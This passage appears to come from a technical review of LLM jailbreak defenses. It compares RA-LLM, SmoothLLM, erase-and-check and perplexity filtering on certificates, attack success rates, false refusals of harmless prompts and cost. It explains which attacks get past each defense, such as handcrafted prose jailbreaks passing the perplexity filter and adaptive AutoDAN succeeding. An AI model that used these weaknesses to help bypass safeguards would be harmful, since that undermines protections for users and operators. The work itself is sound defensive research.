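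The argument is sound, but the theorem covers almost nothing at RA-LLM's default settings. With *p* = 0.3 and a 20-token suffix, the first condition requires a request of at least 47 tokens. The example's request has only 20. Kumar and colleagues count 33 tokens in the longest harmful request in AdvBench, so the theorem covers no AdvBench request with a suffix of this length.

Longer requests don't help. With *N* = 50 and *M* = 20, RA-LLM deletes 21 of the 70 tokens. The chance of deleting all 20 adversarial tokens is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so *c* is almost exactly 1. With *t* = 0.2, the model would have to refuse the padded request more than 120% of the time, which is impossible.

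Only a single-token attack can satisfy the conditions. In that case *c* is about 0.7, so the model must refuse the padded request more than 90% of the time. With two added tokens, *t* + *c* exceeds 1.1, and a refusal rate can't be above 1.

Deleting more tokens would help in theory, but to cover a 20-token block with *t* = 0.2, the chance of removing the whole block must exceed 20%. That requires deleting more than 92% of the prompt, which would leave very little of the request for the model to refuse.

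Even so, RA-LLM may work in practice. Its proof assumes that the attack succeeds on every copy in which even one adversarial token remains. GCG suffixes usually stop working when damaged, and RA-LLM relies on this fragility, but its theorem doesn't take it into account.

Theorem 3.1 assumes enough random copies for the measured refusal rate to settle near the true one, whereas SmoothLLM's formula gives a probability for a particular number of copies. Suppose the model's true refusal rate on an attack's shortened copies were 25%, which is above the 20% threshold. With 20 copies and five refusals needed, RA-LLM would still reject the attack only 59% of the time.

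Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) later use the same count in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* and try to make it practical. They hide all but a small random sample of the user's tokens in each copy and take a majority vote. A smaller sample is more likely to miss every adversarial token, but it gives the model less to judge. They therefore fine-tune the model to recognize requests with many tokens missing, which gives up RA-LLM's advantage of leaving the model unchanged.

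Their certificate also appears to contain an error. Let *z* be the probability that a copy contains none of the tokens the attacker altered. Cheng and colleagues require the winning label's lead in the vote to exceed 1 − 2*z*, but the worst-case reasoning behind RA-LLM's theorem implies that it must exceed 2 − 2*z*. If *z* were one half, the printed condition would certify a 60–40 majority, even though the attacker could influence half the copies and overturn it.

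### The perplexity filter

The perplexity filter has no certificate, and its threshold can't provide one because a harmful request can be written in ordinary prose. Kumar and colleagues cite perplexity filtering as an example of a defense that targets one weakness of existing attacks, so a stronger attack can break it.

### A label, a vote and a refusal

Erase-and-check's theorem guarantees a prompt's label, which doesn't depend on the protected model, so the guarantee holds even for a model with no safety training. It doesn't cover the 8% of AdvBench requests that the Llama 2 filter misses.

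SmoothLLM's formula gives the probability that a vote succeeds, as measured by the judge JB. The proof assumes that JB correctly identifies harmful responses. In the GCG experiments, JB is a list of phrases, and a vote succeeds if the returned response contains any of them. A response that apologizes and then gives the harmful answer would therefore count as a success.

RA-LLM's theorem guarantees that the user receives a refusal. Its reliance on phrase matching to detect refusals matters less here, because RA-LLM withholds the answer even if the refusals it counted came from the model's confusion.

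None of the three results limits how often a defense rejects harmless prompts. For example, erase-and-check would have a certified detection rate of 100% if its filter flagged every text.

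## Attacks stopped, harmless requests refused and computing cost

None of the original papers tests all four defenses together, and the four groups attacked different models and judged success by different rules. Cao and colleagues and Robey and colleagues each compared their own defense with the perplexity filter, however, so the filter can serve as a common reference point. These are the attack success rates they measured:

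| Test | Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | The group's own defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | GCG | 98.7% | 0% | RA-LLM: 10.7% |
| Cao and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | Handcrafted jailbreaks | 98.7% | 100% | RA-LLM: 12.0% |
| Robey and colleagues, average of four models | GCG | 23.75% | 0.5% | SmoothLLM: 0.75% |
| Robey and colleagues, average of four models | PAIR | 53% | 35.75% | SmoothLLM: 21.25% |

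The perplexity filter stops almost every GCG attack. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the windowed version caught every GCG prompt on all five models. Handcrafted jailbreaks, which are ordinary prose, all get past the filter. The 100% in the table for these jailbreaks apparently counts prompts that pass the filter, not prompts that the model answers. The table also gives 100% for Guanaco-7B, which answered only 94.7% of them without a defense.

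In the PAIR test, the perplexity filter's apparent benefit came mostly from GPT-3.5, where it cut the attack success rate from 76% to 15%. It cut the rate only from 50% to 43% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 81% on Vicuna. SmoothLLM did better on all three models, cutting the rate to 12% on GPT-3.5, 25% on GPT-4 and 47% on Vicuna.

SmoothLLM seems to do better than RA-LLM against GCG. On AdvBench requests, SmoothLLM could reduce the attack success rate on Vicuna-13B from 98% to below 1%. Its advantage is a little surprising, because RA-LLM rejects a prompt when about a fifth of the copies draw refusals, while SmoothLLM needs half. SmoothLLM's character changes may damage a suffix more thoroughly than RA-LLM's token deletions, but the gap may also reflect the different sizes of Vicuna and different attack prompts used in the two studies.

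SmoothLLM's headline results are somewhat flattering because Robey and colleagues tried many combinations of *N* and *q* and reported the best one for each model. With the best settings, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. The factor was about six in the comparison with the perplexity filter, where SmoothLLM used ten copies and *q* = 5% throughout.

### Automated natural-language jailbreaks

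Cao and colleagues report in their abstract that RA-LLM reduces attack success rates from nearly 100% to "around 10% or less". The results in the body of the paper roughly match this, ranging from 6.7% to 12.0% for GCG and handcrafted jailbreaks on Vicuna, Guanaco and GPT-3.5.

An appendix contains weaker results against AutoDAN and TAP. AutoDAN still succeeded 42.0% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 90.7% without RA-LLM, and 16.7% of the time on Guanaco. TAP succeeded 16.0% of the time on Vicuna and 12.7% on Guanaco, down from 98.0% on both. Part of the reason may be that deleting 30% of the tokens leaves most of a long scenario in place, although RA-LLM stopped 88% of handcrafted scenarios on Vicuna, and those are long too. AutoDAN starts from a handcrafted scenario and keeps the changes that work best on the target model, so its prompts may still work after losing more text than a handcrafted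 one could.

These ASRs are measured using the same refusal phrases that RA-LLM checks for when deciding whether to accept a prompt. Any prompt that RA-LLM accepts has already produced a response without a refusal phrase, so it automatically counts as a successful attack. The 42.0% is therefore the share of AutoDAN prompts that RA-LLM accepted. A judge that assessed the content of the responses might find fewer harmful answers, with or without the defense.

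Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *AISafetyLab*, used a judge of this kind and tested all four defenses under the same conditions. They attacked Vicuna-7B with 50 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and had the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 score the responses. Their attacks included AutoDAN and Cipher, which conducts the conversation in an encrypted form:

| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | RA-LLM |
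|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 92.0% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 66.0% | 30.0% |
| Cipher | 33.8% | 20.5% | 13.3% | 21.8% | 3.1% |

RA-LLM did best of the four defenses against both attacks. With only 50 requests, the gap between SmoothLLM and erase-and-check on AutoDAN could easily be chance, but RA-LLM's lead is too large for that. Its low threshold for refusing probably helps. When each copy has a 30% chance of being refused, SmoothLLM with ten copies refuses the request only 15% of the time, compared with at least 76% for RA-LLM.

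However, Prompt Guard, a classifier trained to recognize jailbreaks, was a stronger defense than RA-LLM in the test. It stopped every AutoDAN and Cipher attack.

Erase-and-check did much better in an earlier comparison. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) proposed a successor to SmoothLLM and compared it with older defenses, using GPT-3.5 as the judge. On Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN succeeded 2% of the time against erase-and-check and 56% against SmoothLLM with swaps. PAIR succeeded 10% and 46% of the time, respectively, and GCG never succeeded against either defense.

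The certificate for erase-and-check doesn't cover most such jailbreaks, so these results depend on which ones the safety filter detects. A stricter filter is the most likely explanation for the difference between 2% and 66% on AutoDAN. It would also be consistent with the large losses on harmless tasks that Ji and colleagues measured for erase-and-check.

### Adaptive attacks

All four groups also tested attacks adapted to their own defenses. RA-LLM was tested in three ways. In the first test, the attack success rate stayed at 6% or below, but the adapted attacks also worked less well on the undefended model. In the second, the rate was zero, and in the third, the search for an attack made no progress. An adapted form of GCG was no stronger against SmoothLLM than ordinary GCG. Attacks designed to evade the perplexity filter mostly lost their effect on the model, although some still got through.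 Kumar and colleagues used GCG to reduce their DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero, but GreedyEC, the version of erase-and-check that searches for tokens to erase, still caught more than 94% of the attacks.

A failed search for a working attack doesn't necessarily mean the defense is strong. Cao and colleagues suspect that the attack methods in their second test failed because RA-LLM's fixed refusal message gave them no feedback to improve on, and Jain and colleagues limit their conclusion to the optimizers available at the time. Ji and colleagues later had more success with adaptive AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna-13B, which succeeded 60% of the time against erase-and-check and 56% against SmoothLLM with swaps, compared with 90% against the undefended model. *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026) describes an attack on AI agents that often succeeded against either RA-LLM or a perplexity filter.

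### Harmless requests

RA-LLM refused only a few more harmless requests than the undefended models did. Its benign answering rate on Vicuna was 98.7%, compared with 99.3% without the defense, a difference of one query out of 150. On Guanaco the rate fell from 95.3% to 92.0%, or five queries, and on GPT-3.5 it didn't change. Raising the refusal threshold *t* from 0.2 to 0.35 let RA-LLM answer as many harmless queries as undefended Vicuna, but it also raised GCG's success rate from 10.7% to 15.3%.

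The perplexity filter's results show how much these figures depend on the test. On the same 150 search queries, it passed 98% with Vicuna and 100% with Guanaco. On the more varied instructions of AlpacaEval, Jain and colleagues found that the ordinary version flagged 6% of prompts and the windowed version 9%, averaged over five models. With Vicuna, the figures were 11% and 15%. The two groups also set the threshold differently, which may account for some of the gap. Jain and colleagues put the loss at about one harmless request in ten, which they consider untenable if the filter is used alone.

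In suffix mode with up to 20 tokens erased, erase-and-check labeled 97% of safe prompts correctly with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with DistilBERT. The 98% comes from only 120 prompts, so it reflects about two false alarms. In insertion mode, DistilBERT still labeled 98.3% correctly with up to 30 tokens erased. The Llama 2 filter's accuracy fell faster, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to 12 tokens. Real requests would probably cause more false alarms, because ChatGPT generated all the safe prompts and the DistilBERT filter had been trained on others from the same collection.

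SmoothLLM's main drawback is worse answers, because the user receives a reply to an altered prompt. Robey and colleagues measured this on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. Its questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Patches reduced accuracy the least. With *q* = 5% and 20 copies, they lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 77.4% to 71.9% and Llama 2's from 76.7% to 70.3%. With swaps and ten copies, Vicuna scored 66.1% and Llama 2 62.1%.

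Vicuna scored 33.1% on OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, without SmoothLLM and 23.2% with it, using ten copies of each prompt and swapping 5% of the characters. Each question has four choices, so the defended model did no better than guessing. Robey and colleagues describe the two scores as particularly close, which understates the drop.

On AlpacaEval, Ji and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. Vicuna-13B won 86.9% of these comparisons without a defense, 62.8% with erase-and-check and 58.7% with SmoothLLM using swaps. On a benchmark of precise instructions, such as writing only in lower case, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 46.8% to 22.9% with erase-and-check and 18.7% with SmoothLLM. The losses for erase-and-check are far larger than a false alarm rate of 2 or 3% would suggest. Ji and colleagues attribute them to the defense rejecting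 harmless prompts.

### Time, calls and prices

Undefended Vicuna took 20.97 seconds on average to respond to an attack prompt, and RA-LLM added 3.93 seconds, or 19%. The added time is this low partly because Cao and colleagues timed only attacks, and RA-LLM stops testing copies of a prompt once enough have been refused, which can happen after a handful.

Harmless requests take longer to check. If four refusals are enough for rejection, RA-LLM must try at least 17 of the 20 copies before accepting a prompt, because until then the remaining copies could still bring the total to four. Trying all 20 copies took 9.26 seconds, so checking a harmless request would take about 7.9 to 9.3 seconds. That is around 40% of the normal response time in this test, and the proportion would be higher for shorter answers. Most users of a public chatbot are presumably not attacking it, so this range is a better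 estimate of RA-LLM's usual delay than 3.93 seconds.

Customers who pay by the token face a different calculation. Cao and colleagues give the extra cost, relative to the undefended model, as at most

$$\frac{C_{\text{extra}}}{C_{\text{LLM}}}=\frac{n\left[(1-p)\,l_{\text{in}}c_{\text{in}}+t_{\max}c_{\text{out}}\right]}{l_{\text{in}}c_{\text{in}}+l_{\text{out}}c_{\text{out}}},$$

where $l_{\text{in}}$ and $l_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens, $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are their prices, and $t_{\max}=10$ is the most tokens that the model writes for each copy. The formula ignores early stopping.

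In 2023, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens. The test prompts averaged about 23 tokens and the answers 275, so an undefended response cost about 1.7 cents. RA-LLM added 2.1 cents, or 125%.

RA-LLM's relative cost rises sharply with prompt length, because it sends 70% of the prompt to the model 20 more times. With a 2,000-token input and the same answer length, the undefended response would cost 7.7 cents and RA-LLM would add 85 cents, about 11 times as much. This ratio approaches 14 as the input grows.

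SmoothLLM generates *N* full responses, so with ten copies it costs about ten times as much as an undefended response, whatever the length of the prompt. That is more than four times the cost of RA-LLM for the short test prompts. But at the same GPT-4 prices and answer length, RA-LLM costs more than ten-copy SmoothLLM once the prompt exceeds about 900 tokens.

The extra computation is a bigger problem than the delay, because the model can process the copies of a prompt at the same time. On one graphics processor, SmoothLLM with swaps took 3.66 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.21 seconds with ten.

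Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker bears most of the computing burden, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix. They say SmoothLLM needs five to six orders of magnitude fewer queries, but with ten copies of each prompt the ratio is 25,600, which is closer to four orders of magnitude. They also don't account for an attacker reusing a successful suffix on many requests, while the defender has to run the copies for every prompt, including harmless ones.

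Erase-and-check makes many more calls, but each call only classifies a prompt. Infusion mode needs more than 600 billion checks for the 40-token example, which would take about two years at 10,000 checks a second. Erase-and-check can stop early only when it rejects a prompt, so harmless requests need every check.

The small DistilBERT filter makes erase-and-check practical in suffix and insertion modes. Insertion mode took 0.30 seconds per safe prompt with up to 20 tokens erased. Infusion mode took 0.32 seconds with up to two tokens erased, 4.59 seconds with up to four and 28.11 seconds with up to six. The Llama 2 filter was up to 20 times slower than DistilBERT in suffix mode and up to 40 times slower in insertion mode. GreedyEC, which offers no certified guarantee, took less than 0.06 seconds.

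The perplexity filter needs only one pass over the prompt and generates no text. In tests by Cao and colleagues, it added 1.45 seconds, or 7%, to Vicuna's 20.97 seconds.

### Newer models and current practice

The models in these tests are now old. In 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, erase-and-check and a version of perplexity filtering on six newer open-weight models, but did not test RA-LLM. They used 100 natural-language jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. The average attack success rate was 13.3% with no defense, 15.2% with SmoothLLM, 13.2% with erase-and-check and 11.5% with the perplexity filter.

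Pratap and colleagues conclude that defenses sometimes make models less safe, but other results in their study make this hard to accept. The largest increase they report is for Microsoft's Phi-4, which answered 24% of the attacks without a defense and 38% with SmoothLLM. However, Phi-4's attack success rate (ASR) also fell from 24% to 11% with the perplexity filter, which flagged no prompts and so can't have changed any outcome. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, yet the ASR on a DeepSeek model rose from 0 to 11% with it. Something other than the defenses must have caused these changes, such as random variation between runs, and it may also explain the increase under SmoothLLM. The finding that none of the three defenses helped much is more convincing, since it fits what each was designed to detect.

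Pratap and colleagues say that models companies serve through an API now come with moderation and abuse detection, while models people run on their own computers have neither. If local operators use a jailbreak defense, it is usually a wrapper around the model, like the defenses compared here. Their choice of model seems to matter more than the defense. Four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks with no defense, whereas IBM's Granite 4.1 answered at least 43% of them under each of the three defenses.
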